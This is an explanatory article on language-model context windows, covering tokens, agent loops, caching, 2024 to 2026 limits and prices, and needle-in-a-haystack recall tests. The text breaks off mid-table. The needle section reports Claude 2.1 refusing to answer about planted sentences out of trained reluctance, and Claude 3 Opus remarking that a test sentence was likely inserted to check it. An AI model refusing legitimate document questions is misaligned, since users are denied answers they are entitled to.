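# Context-window limits of leading language models in 2024 and what they meant for agents reading long documents

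## What a context window is and how an agent fills it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it in small pieces called tokens. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both the text it receives and the text it writes. In 2024 the leading commercial models had windows of 128,000 to 2 million tokens. Developers were by then using these models to build agents, which are programs that call a model in a loop, carry out the action it chooses each time, and feed the result back in. An agent reading a large web page or a code repository handles far more text than a person types into a chat, and the window limits how much of that text the model can process in one call.

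### Tokens

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Capitals and spaces can change the token, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it can all be different tokens. In May 2023, Anthropic raised the context window of its Claude model from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) put the new size at around 75,000 words and the full text of *The Great Gatsby* at 72,000 tokens.

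The ratio of words to tokens depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits the text, and companies change their tokenizers. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two models with the same window of 1 million tokens, but one holds about 750,000 words and the other about 555,000. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 can produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text, depending on the type of text. A window can therefore hold about a quarter fewer words even though its token limit is unchanged. Comparisons between companies need the same caution because their tokenizers differ.

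### What counts against the window

Nearly everything the model reads or writes counts toward the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), all earlier messages, tool definitions, tool results, images, documents, and the model's reply, including its reasoning. OpenAI's *Conversation state* defines the window the same way.

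Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. These steps count as output even though the user often never sees them, so OpenAI advises developers to leave space for both the reasoning and the answer. This space is the output reserve. There is no use in making it larger than the model's output limit, which is a separate cap on how much the model can write in one call. The output limit is usually much smaller than the context window. For example, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a window of 128,000 tokens and an output limit of 16,384.

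Tool definitions can be large. A tool is a function the model can call, such as running a command or opening a page, and the prompt has to give each one's name, purpose and arguments. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that a typical agent connected to five services (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) uses about 55,000 tokens on definitions before the model has done any work. That is more than two fifths of a 128,000-token window, but only about a twentieth of a 1-million-token window. Loading definitions only when the model needs them typically cuts this by over 85%.

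Counting the words in a prompt misses much of what fills the context window. OpenAI's *Counting tokens* notes that tool descriptions add tokens that are hard to count locally, and that dividing the number of characters by four gives inaccurate figures for images and files. Both companies offer a service that counts the tokens in a complete request before the developer sends it.

### The agent loop

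A model keeps nothing between calls; OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chat appears to have memory because a program resends the whole earlier conversation with each new message. In an agent, this program is called the harness. It also runs the model's actions and selects the text included in each call.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes in detail the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The first request contains general instructions, the tool definitions, a description of what the agent may do to the machine, any instructions from the user's configuration files, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call. In Bolin's example, the tool call is a command that prints the project's README file. Codex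 runs the command and sends a second request, which contains everything in the first plus the model's reasoning, the command, and the command's output. The third request builds on the second in the same way.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Ordinary runs are shorter. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 64,924 model calls for 4,641 user requests, an average of about 14 calls per request, across ten agent applications that included coding assistants, web browsing agents and research tools. They also found that tool definitions, raw tool output and safety checks take up more of the context as a session goes on, which they call a tax on the space left for productive work.

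How fast the context grows depends partly on settings that few users look at. For instance, newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the history by default, while most older ones remove it. OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input on every call.

### Why long inputs cost memory and time

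These models are transformers, and attention is the part of a transformer that takes the most computation as inputs get long. For each token, each layer computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. Because every token is compared with every earlier one, doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

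*KV-Fold* (2026) calculates that the full table of scores for a 128,000-token prompt would take about 1 terabyte in a single layer of a model with 32 attention heads (comparisons that run in parallel). The accelerator chip in that study had 40 gigabytes of memory. Practical software solves the memory problem by processing the table in blocks, without ever holding all of it at once, but it still has to make the same number of comparisons.

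But the model needs the keys and values again for every token it writes, so the system stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them each time. The cache grows by a fixed amount with every token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that amount for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. It has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. Storing both a key and a value doubles the total, to 327,680 bytes per token. A single conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 42 gigabytes, and one of 1 million tokens needs 328 gigabytes, more than four of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. Some designs store much less per token (DeepSeek-V2 needs about a fifth as much), but their caches still grow linearly.

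Writing also slows down as the context grows, because the chip has to read the whole cache for each new token. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100, *VeriCache* (2026) puts the time per token at about 5 milliseconds with 5,000 tokens of context and about 25 milliseconds with 500,000. Writing is only five times slower with a hundred times the context because at short lengths the chip spends nearly all its time reading the model's own weights, which are the same size however long the prompt is.

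### Prompt caching

Each new prompt an agent sends is the previous one with something added at the end, so the provider can keep the keys and values from one call and reuse them in the next, a technique called prompt caching. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024), reported that with its longest example prompt, a 100,000-token book, caching cut the wait for the first token of the answer from 11.5 seconds to 2.4 and the cost by 90%. For a ten-turn conversation with long instructions, it cut the cost by 53%.

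The discount has since grown on some models. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of that price on most models. On Claude Fable 5.2, reading it back costs a fortieth of the normal price, or $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Each reuse restarts the five minutes at no extra charge. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching significantly reduced the cost of long agent tasks on all four models tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

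However, cached work can be reused only up to the first difference between the old prompt and the new one. Bolin lists changes that cause cache misses in Codex, such as switching models or changing the set of tools in the middle of a conversation. An early bug caused misses because Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order. When the user changes a permission setting, Codex now appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier text alone. Caching therefore gives harness designers a reason to keep adding to the history and never clean it up, which keeps the cost per token low but fills the window faster.

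Cached tokens take up as much of the context window as uncached ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, caching "changes what you pay for those tokens, not whether they count".

### How many calls fit

A short formula gives the number of calls an agent can make before the window is full. It assumes that the harness only ever appends. The symbols are:

- W, the context window, in tokens
- S, the fixed text that goes into every call: instructions, tool definitions and the user's task
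- R, the output reserve
- d, the tokens that each step adds to the history, meaning the model's action, any reasoning that stays in the history, and the observation (the page, file or command output that the agent gets back)
- n, the number of calls

The first call has an input of S tokens, the second S + d, and the last S + (n − 1)d. That last input has to fit in the window with the reserve still free, so S + (n − 1)d + R ≤ W. Rearranging gives

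**n ≤ 1 + (W − S − R)/d**

rounded down to a whole number. The quantity W − S − R is the token budget, the room left for everything the agent does and sees.

An agent builder can't change W except by choosing another model, but has a good deal of control over d. Halving d doubles the number of steps that fit after the first call, as doubling the token budget would. Doubling the window adds slightly more steps than that if S and R stay the same, because all the added tokens are available for steps.

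The window limits each call separately. The cost of a run depends on the input to all the calls together, and this grows differently. Adding up S, S + d, S + 2d and so on over n calls gives a total input of

**nS + d·n(n − 1)/2**

The second term comes from the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1), which equals n(n − 1)/2. It grows with the square of the number of calls because the harness sends each observation again with every later call, so the first is sent again n − 1 times, the second n − 2 times, and so on. In a long run, this term makes up most of the total, and doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples that total. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same pattern in its single-agent runs, where the prompt grew linearly with the number of tool calls and the running total grew quadratically.

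*Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares resending the whole history every turn with using a harness that limits the context to a fixed size. If each turn adds 500 tokens and the limit is 4,000, resending the whole history takes about 6 times as much input over 100 turns and about 13 times as much over 200.

Prompt caching makes the square term much cheaper but does not remove it. Bolin writes that running the model is linear with cache hits, which is true of the tokens processed from scratch. These total only S + (n − 1)d over the whole run. But the provider still charges something for each cached token on each call, and every new token still attends to the entire history.

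In real agents, d varies from step to step, since one command may print three lines and the next a whole file. The limit on n still holds if d is the average over the run, because only the sum of the additions matters. The total input also depends on when the large additions come. The harness resends an early observation more often than a late one, so two runs with the same average can have quite different totals. The average is also hard to know in advance. *TokenCast* (2026) cites earlier work in which runs of the same task differed by a factor of up to 30 in the tokens they used.

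### What happens at the limit

If the input alone is larger than the window, Anthropic's service returns an error. If the input fits but leaves less room than the developer requested for output, the service rejects the request by default for models before Claude 4.5, including all those of 2024. Models from Claude 4.5 onward write until they reach the limit, and the response includes a label giving the reason they stopped. According to OpenAI's documentation, output beyond the limit may be missing from the response.

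A truncated reply causes more trouble for an agent than for a person reading a chat, because it may stop in the middle of a tool call, and the harness can't run an incomplete command. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends retrying with a higher output limit if the reply reached the limit the developer set. If the context window itself is full, raising that limit won't help, and the harness has to remove some of the input.

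Most harnesses try to act before that point. The crudest method is to drop the oldest turns. Claude's chat interface can do this, and *Conversations API*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a "truncation" setting for choosing between dropping turns and returning an error. A harness can also clear old tool results while keeping the conversation around them, or replace the history with a short written state. The latter is called compaction, and Codex does it automatically once the token count passes a threshold. All of these methods can discard a detail the agent later needs. They also change text near the beginning of the prompt, so the cache no longer matches from that point on, and the next call is billed at full price for the rest of the prompt.

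## The limits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2024

For most of 2024, OpenAI's models had context windows of 128,000 tokens and Anthropic's had 200,000. Google's rose from 128,000 to 2 million between February and June. The table lists these limits with output limits, prices and access terms. For comparison, it also includes Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral AI's Mistral Large 2 and Cohere's Command R+. Prices are in dollars per million input tokens and date from when each model first went on sale to developers, meaning customers of a company's API, the service through which programs call its models.

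| Model | Date | Context window | Output limit | Input price | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 128,000 | 4,096 | $10 | All paying developers |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128,000 | 4,096; 16,384 from August | $5 | All paying developers |
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | 128,000 | 32,768 | $15 | At first, developers who had paid OpenAI at least $1,000 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 200,000 | 100,000 | $15 | At first, developers who had paid OpenAI at least $1,000 |
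| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 200,000 | 4,096 | $15 | All developers |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 200,000 | 4,096; 8,192 from July | $3 | All developers |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | 128,000 as standard; 2 million from June | 8,192 | $3.50; $7 for prompts above 128,000 tokens | Private preview, then all developers |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 1 million | 8,192 | $0.35; $0.70 for prompts above 128,000 tokens | All developers |
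| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 128,000 | Depends on the host | Free to download; hosts set their own prices | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 128,000 | No separate limit | $3 | All developers; weights free for research |
| Command R+ | April 2024 | 128,000 | About 4,000 | $3 | All developers; weights free for non-commercial use |

GPT-4 Turbo came out in late 2023 but was still OpenAI's main long-context model when 2024 began. OpenAI said it could take more than 300 pages of text in one prompt. Its window was 128,000 tokens and its input price was $10 per million tokens, compared with 32,000 tokens and $60 for the largest earlier version of GPT-4. In August 2024 OpenAI halved GPT-4o's input price to $2.50 per million tokens, and in October Google cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's to $1.25 for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

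### Who could use the longest windows

The largest context window a company announced was often unavailable to most customers at first. Google (2024) introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February with a window of up to 1 million tokens, five times the largest then publicly available. The standard window was 128,000 tokens, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. Developers had to sign up for a private preview to use the full million, which Google called experimental and warned would be slow.

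By May, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller, faster Gemini 1.5 Flash were available with 1-million-token context windows in more than 200 countries and territories, but a 2-million-token version of Pro had a waitlist (Velloso and Woodward, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*). Google ended the waitlist on 27 June and gave all developers access to the 2-million-token version (Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2*).

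Anthropic also offered a smaller window than it said its models could handle. *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's March 2024 announcement that all three Claude 3 models were "capable of accepting inputs exceeding 1 million tokens". The same announcement set the window at 200,000 tokens and said only that Anthropic might offer the larger size to select customers. Ordinary developers got a window that size 17 months later.

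OpenAI's Assistants API, launched along with GPT-4 Turbo, offered a different way around the limit by storing conversations in threads that could be "infinitely long". Developers could keep adding messages without getting an error. But the model still had a window of 128,000 tokens, so OpenAI's software chose which part of a longer thread to give it.

### Chat products

People who used these models through a chat product often got a smaller context window than developers did. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 8,000 tokens on the free plan and 32,000 on Plus, the $20-a-month subscription, even when the underlying model had a window of 128,000. A 50,000-token contract could therefore be too long for a Plus subscriber's chat, even though the same model could read all of it through the API. But Google gave Gemini Advanced subscribers 1 million tokens from May, and in September Anthropic introduced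 a business plan for Claude with 500,000, more than it offered developers.

The gap was still there in 2026. AI Toolbox (2026), which makes browser extensions for chat products, reports that the Gemini app gives free users 32,000 tokens, AI Plus subscribers 128,000, and AI Pro and Ultra subscribers 1 million. The free limit is about 3% of what Google's models accept through the API. Android Authority criticised Google for not making the difference between the model's window and the chat's clearer.

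Agents normally call models through the API, so the API limits are the ones that matter to agent builders. A failure on a long document in a chat window is therefore poor evidence of what an agent using the same model could do.

### Why the figures are not directly comparable

Each company's tokenizer splits text differently. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 Gemini tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so 1 million tokens is about 600,000 to 800,000 words. OpenAI's rule of thumb of 75 words per 100 tokens falls within that range, so the two companies' token counts for English prose in 2024 probably differed only modestly.

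Models with the same token limit could hold very different amounts of text in languages other than English, even if they came from the same company. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both had windows of 128,000 tokens, but GPT-4o had a new tokenizer with about twice as many entries in its vocabulary. In OpenAI's sample sentences, the old tokenizer used 1.1 times as many tokens as the new one for English and 2.9 times as many for Hindi. If those samples are typical, GPT-4o's window held nearly three times as much Hindi as GPT-4 Turbo's.

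The companies also defined the context window differently. OpenAI and Anthropic counted the input and the reply together. Google published separate limits for input and output, and was still doing so in 2025. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens and an output limit of 65,536. In 2024 this difference hardly affected the comparison, because an output limit of 8,192 tokens is less than 1% of a million-token window.

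Output limits were easy to miss because OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 Turbo and Google's three announcements about Gemini 1.5 did not give them. GPT-4 Turbo could write up to 4,096 tokens per call, or about 3,000 words, which was roughly a thirtieth of what it could read. Most steps an agent takes are short commands that fit easily within that limit, but a long file or document it has to write may not.

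Price was the last difference. Google charged twice as much per token once a prompt passed 128,000 tokens, and the higher rate applied to the whole prompt. At the May 2024 price, sending 128,000 tokens to Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 45 cents and sending 129,000 cost 90. Filling each model's window once, at launch prices, cost:

- GPT-4o (128,000 tokens): $0.64
- Gemini 1.5 Flash (1 million): $0.70
- GPT-4 Turbo (128,000): $1.28
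- Claude 3 Opus (200,000): $3
- Gemini 1.5 Pro (2 million): $14

A single question about a large archive might well be worth $14, but ten agent calls with the window nearly full would have cost about $140 without caching. Kilpatrick and colleagues acknowledged that costs could rise as the window grew. Google launched context caching, its version of prompt caching, on the same day it made the 2-million-token window generally available.

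### A 150,000-token report

Suppose a company wants a model to correct the errors in a 150,000-token report, about 112,000 words, and return the complete text. The instructions take another 1,000 tokens, so the input is 151,000 tokens and the output about 150,000.

Most of the models in the table couldn't fit the whole report in their context windows. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+ all had windows of 128,000 tokens, so the developer would have had to split the report first. The Claude models, the two Gemini 1.5 models and, from December, o1 could take it whole.

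None of these could return the whole report in one call:

- **Claude 3 Opus** had 49,000 tokens of its window left after reading the input, and could write only 4,096 of them in one reply. The full report would have taken 37 replies.
- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet**, with its later limit of 8,192, would have needed 19.
- **Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash** had at least 849,000 tokens to spare. They also had a limit of 8,192, so they would have needed 19 replies as well.
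- **o1** could write up to 100,000 tokens, but had room for only 49,000, and its reasoning used up part of that. It would have needed at least four.

A higher output limit would have solved the problem for Gemini but not for Claude, whose 200,000-token window is too small to hold both the report and its corrected copy, which together come to about 300,000 tokens.

The obvious workaround was to ask for the report in parts. If the harness keeps each corrected part in the history, the formula from the previous section gives the number of calls that fit. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, W is 200,000, S is 151,000, and both R and d are 8,192:

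n ≤ 1 + (200,000 − 151,000 − 8,192)/8,192 = 5.98

Only five calls fit, and they return about 41,000 tokens, just over a quarter of the report. After that the harness has to remove earlier parts of the report from the history, and the model can no longer check that a name or figure it corrected in chapter 2 matches the one in chapter 9. Gemini 1.5 Pro could keep everything, since its input would have been just under 300,000 tokens by the nineteenth call.

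If the harness instead sends only the original report with each request, 19 calls use 2.87 million tokens of input. Without caching, that would have cost about $8.60 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $20 with Gemini 1.5 Pro at its May price, plus $2 to $3 for the output. It was far cheaper to ask the model for a list of corrections and have an ordinary program apply them. Correcting 200 errors this way takes perhaps 10,000 tokens of output, which fits in one or two replies.

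### The move to 1 million tokens

OpenAI released its first model with a window of about 1 million tokens, GPT-4.1, in April 2025. Anthropic followed in August with a public beta that raised Claude Sonnet 4's limit fivefold (*Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, 2025). At first, only developers in Anthropic's fourth usage tier or above could use the larger window, which according to Willison meant buying at least $400 of credit. They also had to turn it on with a setting in each request.

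Anthropic charged more for long prompts, as Google had since 2024. For prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, input cost $3 per million tokens and output cost $15. Above that, input cost $6 and output cost $22.50. Willison noted that he had not seen Anthropic vary its prices by length before. By then Google had raised its threshold from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens.

Anthropic had dropped this surcharge from its most expensive models by September 2026. Its rate card for that generation lists the context length for Claude Mythos 5.1's pricing as "All", and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* confirms that Fable 5.1 has the same pricing. However, ClaudeFast's *Every Claude Model*, a guide from a company that sells add-ons for Claude, lists a surcharge for the small Claude Haiku 5.5, whose input price rises from $0.10 to $0.50 per million tokens above 100,000 tokens. This fivefold increase is steeper than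 Sonnet 4's and starts at half the length.

OpenAI and Google both released newer models with smaller context windows. OpenAI went back to 400,000 tokens with GPT-5 in August 2025. A copy of Microsoft's model limits kept by Lassfolk shows that the February 2026 version of GPT-5.3 Codex still had 400,000, of which 272,000 could be input, and that GPT-5.4 raised the window to 1,050,000 in March. In June 2024, any developer could use 2 million tokens on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google cut this to about 1 million with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its newest models in December 2026 still have about that much.

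Meta advertised a much larger window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, whose weights it released in April 2025. Wild and Free Tools, a site with a token calculator, puts that at 18,000 to 25,000 pages. But Meta trained the model on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the advertised window, and relied on it to generalise to longer ones. Developers also need a host with enough memory to serve the full window.

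### The limits in December 2026

The leading models from all three companies now have windows of about 1 million tokens.

| Model | Date | Context window | Output limit | Input price | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $8 | All developers; paid Claude plans |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 1,050,000, of which 922,000 may be input | 128,000 | $8; $16 for prompts above 272,000 tokens | All developers |
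| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 Nov 2026 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default; up to about 1 million | $3 | All developers; AI Pro and Ultra plans |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 2026 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default; up to about 1 million | $4 since 1 December | Developers; AI Ultra plan |

The figures for Fable 5.2 come from TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a software directory entry, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same price. The limits and prices for GPT-6.2 Astra come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), and TrustList took them from OpenAI's model page. The limits match those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the September model, which cost $10 per million input tokens. Gemini 4 Argon and the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen have the same limits as Carbon; Argon also has the same price, while Hydrogen costs $1.50.

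OpenAI's input limit of 922,000 tokens is the window minus the output limit, so an agent can't use the last 128,000 tokens for its history even if it writes only short commands. According to AI Toolbox, input and output share the window in the Gemini 4 models.

Tokenizers now make more difference than they did in 2024, at least for Claude. With Anthropic's newer tokenizer, the million tokens of Fable 5.1 hold about 555,000 words. At OpenAI's usual ratio of words to tokens, the 922,000 tokens of input on GPT-6 Astra hold about 690,000. Both models had a list price of $10 per million tokens, but a document of 150,000 words came to about 270,000 tokens on Fable 5.1 and cost $2.70 to read, against 200,000 tokens and $2.00 on GPT-6 Astra. A document of 500,000 words cost about $9 on Fable 5.1 and about $13.30 on GPT-6 Astra, because it exceeded GPT-6 Astra's threshold for higher pricing.

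OpenAI's surcharge, like Google's in 2024, applies to the whole request. Sending 272,000 uncached tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra costs $2.18, and sending 273,000 costs $4.37. The 272,000-token threshold equals the maximum input of OpenAI's earlier 400,000-token models. The surcharge also applies to cached text, which makes up most of an agent's input. Rereading a history of 500,000 cached tokens costs 40 cents a call on GPT-6.2 Astra and 10 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models have the same list price for new input. Agent builders using OpenAI's model therefore have a reason to shorten the history at 272,000 tokens, long before the window is full.

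Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single input price for each Gemini 4 model. The input price of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still doubles when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens.

Output limits have grown faster than context windows since 2024. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-6.2 Astra, the window grew about eightfold and the output limit 31-fold. Reasoning probably explains much of the difference, because a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers would soon reach GPT-4 Turbo's limit of 4,096.

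This changes the result for the 150,000-token report, but not for every model. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can easily read the report, but they need two ordinary calls to return it because each call is limited to 128,000 output tokens. On Claude's newer tokenizer, the report could be as long as 200,000 tokens, which would still take two calls. Anthropic allows 300,000 output tokens for batch requests, which developers submit together and collect later at half price. That is enough for the whole report, but Anthropic offers this limit only on certain models, such as Claude Opus 5, and not on Fable 5.1.

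A Gemini 4 model can return the report in one call if the developer raises the default limit. That costs about $2.70 with Gemini 4 Neon, compared with about $23 for the 19 calls to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Very long replies also take a long time to write. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* measured about 100 tokens per second for that model, so a reply of 128,000 tokens takes about 20 minutes, and a connection can easily time out before then. Since November, Google has charged for Gemini 4 replies longer than 32,000 tokens even when a timeout makes the request fail, as long as the developer can still retrieve the text.

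## Finding one planted sentence: the test behind the 2024 claims

A published limit is the amount of text a model accepts, and it does not measure how well the model can use that text. In 2024 the companies' best-known evidence that their models could use long text was the needle test, often called "needle in a haystack". A tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text about something else and asks the model for the fact in that sentence. Anthropic and Google both reported scores of about 99% at launch.

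### How the test works

The developer Greg Kamradt made the best-known version of the test in November 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, the filler text was a set of essays by Paul Graham, an investor who writes mostly about startups and programming, and the needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day".

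For each trial, the tester cuts the filler to a chosen length, say 64,000 tokens, and inserts the needle at a chosen depth, from 0% (the top of the document) to 100% (the bottom). The model receives the whole text and a question about the best thing to do in San Francisco. Kamradt had a second model, GPT-4, grade the answers. The tester repeats the trial for every combination of length and depth and plots the results on a grid, which shows how often the model misses the needle and where in the window it does so.

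### GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1

Kamradt tested GPT-4 Turbo on documents of 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and put the planted sentence at 15 depths in each. He ran the test twice at the longer lengths. In the grid on his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, 198 of the 225 cells show 100%, seven show zero, and most of the other 20 show between 55% and 65%. The failures came in long documents when the sentence was between 10% and 50% of the way down. The Decoder reports that accuracy began to fall at 73,000 tokens, a little over half the window, and that the model found a sentence at the very top whatever the length.

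For Claude 2.1, which had a window of 200,000 tokens, Kamradt used a finer grid of 35 lengths and 35 depths. Accuracy fell as the input grew. He spaced the depths unevenly, often less than one percentage point apart near the top and bottom of the document and about seven points apart in the middle. Only 7 of the 35 depths were in the middle half. An average over this grid therefore isn't the chance that the model would find a fact placed at random.

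### One added sentence

Anthropic responded within weeks with a change to the prompt, which Willison (2023) described in a link post of 6 December. The new prompt ended with the opening words of Claude's reply, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", so that the model had to continue from there. This raised Claude 2.1's score on Anthropic's evaluation from 27% to 98%.

Anthropic attributed the result to how it had trained Claude 2.1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*. The company had trained the model on difficult long documents to reduce inaccuracies, and as a result it usually declined to answer when a document gave too little support. In one example, Anthropic's researchers put a sentence declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" in the middle of a legal text, and Claude 2.1 refused to recognise the holiday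 when asked about it. The added words overcame this reluctance and also improved answers about sentences that did belong in their documents.

The explanation is persuasive but incomplete. The model could hardly have quoted a sentence it was unable to find, so most of the missing 71 points must have come from how it responded to an odd sentence. However, a constant reluctance would have lowered the score equally at every length, and Kamradt found that accuracy fell as the text got longer. Length therefore also mattered, perhaps because a stray sentence seems less credible when there is more unrelated text around it.

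A refusal is also a failure for the user, because someone who asks about an unusual clause in a contract needs the answer even if nothing else in the contract supports it. The fix also relies on the answer being in a single sentence, which an agent builder often can't know in advance.

A needle score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (Battle, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on needle tests of nine models, including GPT-4 Turbo, with windows from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens.

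### The launch scores of 2024

Anthropic broadened the test for Claude 3. According to *Model Card Claude 3*, each prompt used one of 30 needles picked at random, and the company added a second set of filler text made up of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. It ran 20 variations for each combination of length and depth, up to 200,000 tokens. It also kept a version of the added sentence because this "improves recall by reducing refusals".

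Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives the results for that model alongside the earlier ones:

| Model | Average recall, all lengths | Recall at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Claude 2.1 scored 27% in December but 94.5% in this table, and the prompt seems to be the main reason for the difference. At the full 200,000 tokens, it did slightly better than two of the three Claude 3 models.

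The launch announcement, reprinted as AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), said that Opus surpassed 99% accuracy, which is true of the average. The model card says that Opus consistently achieved over 99% in documents of up to 200,000 tokens, but its table shows 98.3% at 200,000 tokens, or about one miss in every 60 attempts.

Google reported in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the planted text 99% of the time in inputs as long as 1 million tokens. The two companies used different needles, filler and prompts, so their scores can't be used to rank the models.

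Opus sometimes recognized the task as a test. One needle was a sentence calling figs, prosciutto and goat cheese the most delicious pizza topping. Opus quoted it, remarked that it didn't fit with documents about programming languages and startups, and suggested that somebody had inserted it as a joke or to check whether Opus was paying attention. Anthropic acknowledged that the test's artificiality could become a limitation as models improved.

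### What a perfect score establishes

A full grid of correct answers shows that the service isn't silently cutting off part of the input, and that the model can retrieve a sentence from any region of the window, which GPT-4 Turbo could not do reliably in 2023.

The model has to find only one fact in each trial. Suppose it finds any given fact 98.3% of the time, as Claude 3 Opus did at 200,000 tokens, and that its misses are independent. If a task depends on 20 such facts, the model will find all of them only about 71% of the time. The chance of finding each fact may also fall when there are more to find. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, extended Kamradt's test in 2024. Its *Multi Needle in a Haystack* found that models performed worse as they had to retrieve more facts. RULER, a benchmark from the same year, also includes harder needle tasks of this kind.

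The model also does not have to combine information, because the San Francisco sentence answers the question by itself. To answer whether a contract's cancellation fee exceeds its deposit, a model must find two figures that may be 50 pages apart and compare them.

The needle is also easy to recognise. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test on whole novels, points out that a needle unrelated to the text around it is easier to retrieve. The same oddness had made Claude 2.1 refuse to answer, so it can raise or lower a score. The question also usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can often find it by looking for the place where "San Francisco" appears next to "best thing to do".

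### NoLiMa: the same test without the shared words

In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) measured how much shared wording helps a model find the needle. In the standard needle test, about 90% of the words in the question also appear in the needle. In their new test, also called NoLiMa, about 7% do, so the model has to connect the question to the needle through knowledge from its training.

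One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is which character has been to Dresden. The answer is Yuki because the opera house is in Dresden, but the needle doesn't contain the word "Dresden". In a harder version, the question is who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. Other items require common sense, such as knowing that a character who has been vegan for years can't eat fish.

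The test has 58 pairs of questions and needles. The researchers made the filler by joining short random snippets from ten openly licensed books, so that a model could not rely on having memorised a book. They removed sentences whose words were similar enough to those in the questions to confuse the result. They also had Llama 3.3 70B read the books in small chunks and flag any passage that might accidentally answer a question, and one of the researchers checked the flagged passages by hand. With 26 needle positions and five versions of the filler, each model answered 7,540 questions at each length.

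Every model also got a base score from inputs of 250 to 1,000 tokens, which shows whether it knows that the opera house is in Dresden and can answer the question in a short text. The researchers defined a model's effective context length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its base score. They tested 12 models, all with windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The table shows eight of them.

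| Model | Published limit | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Effective context length |
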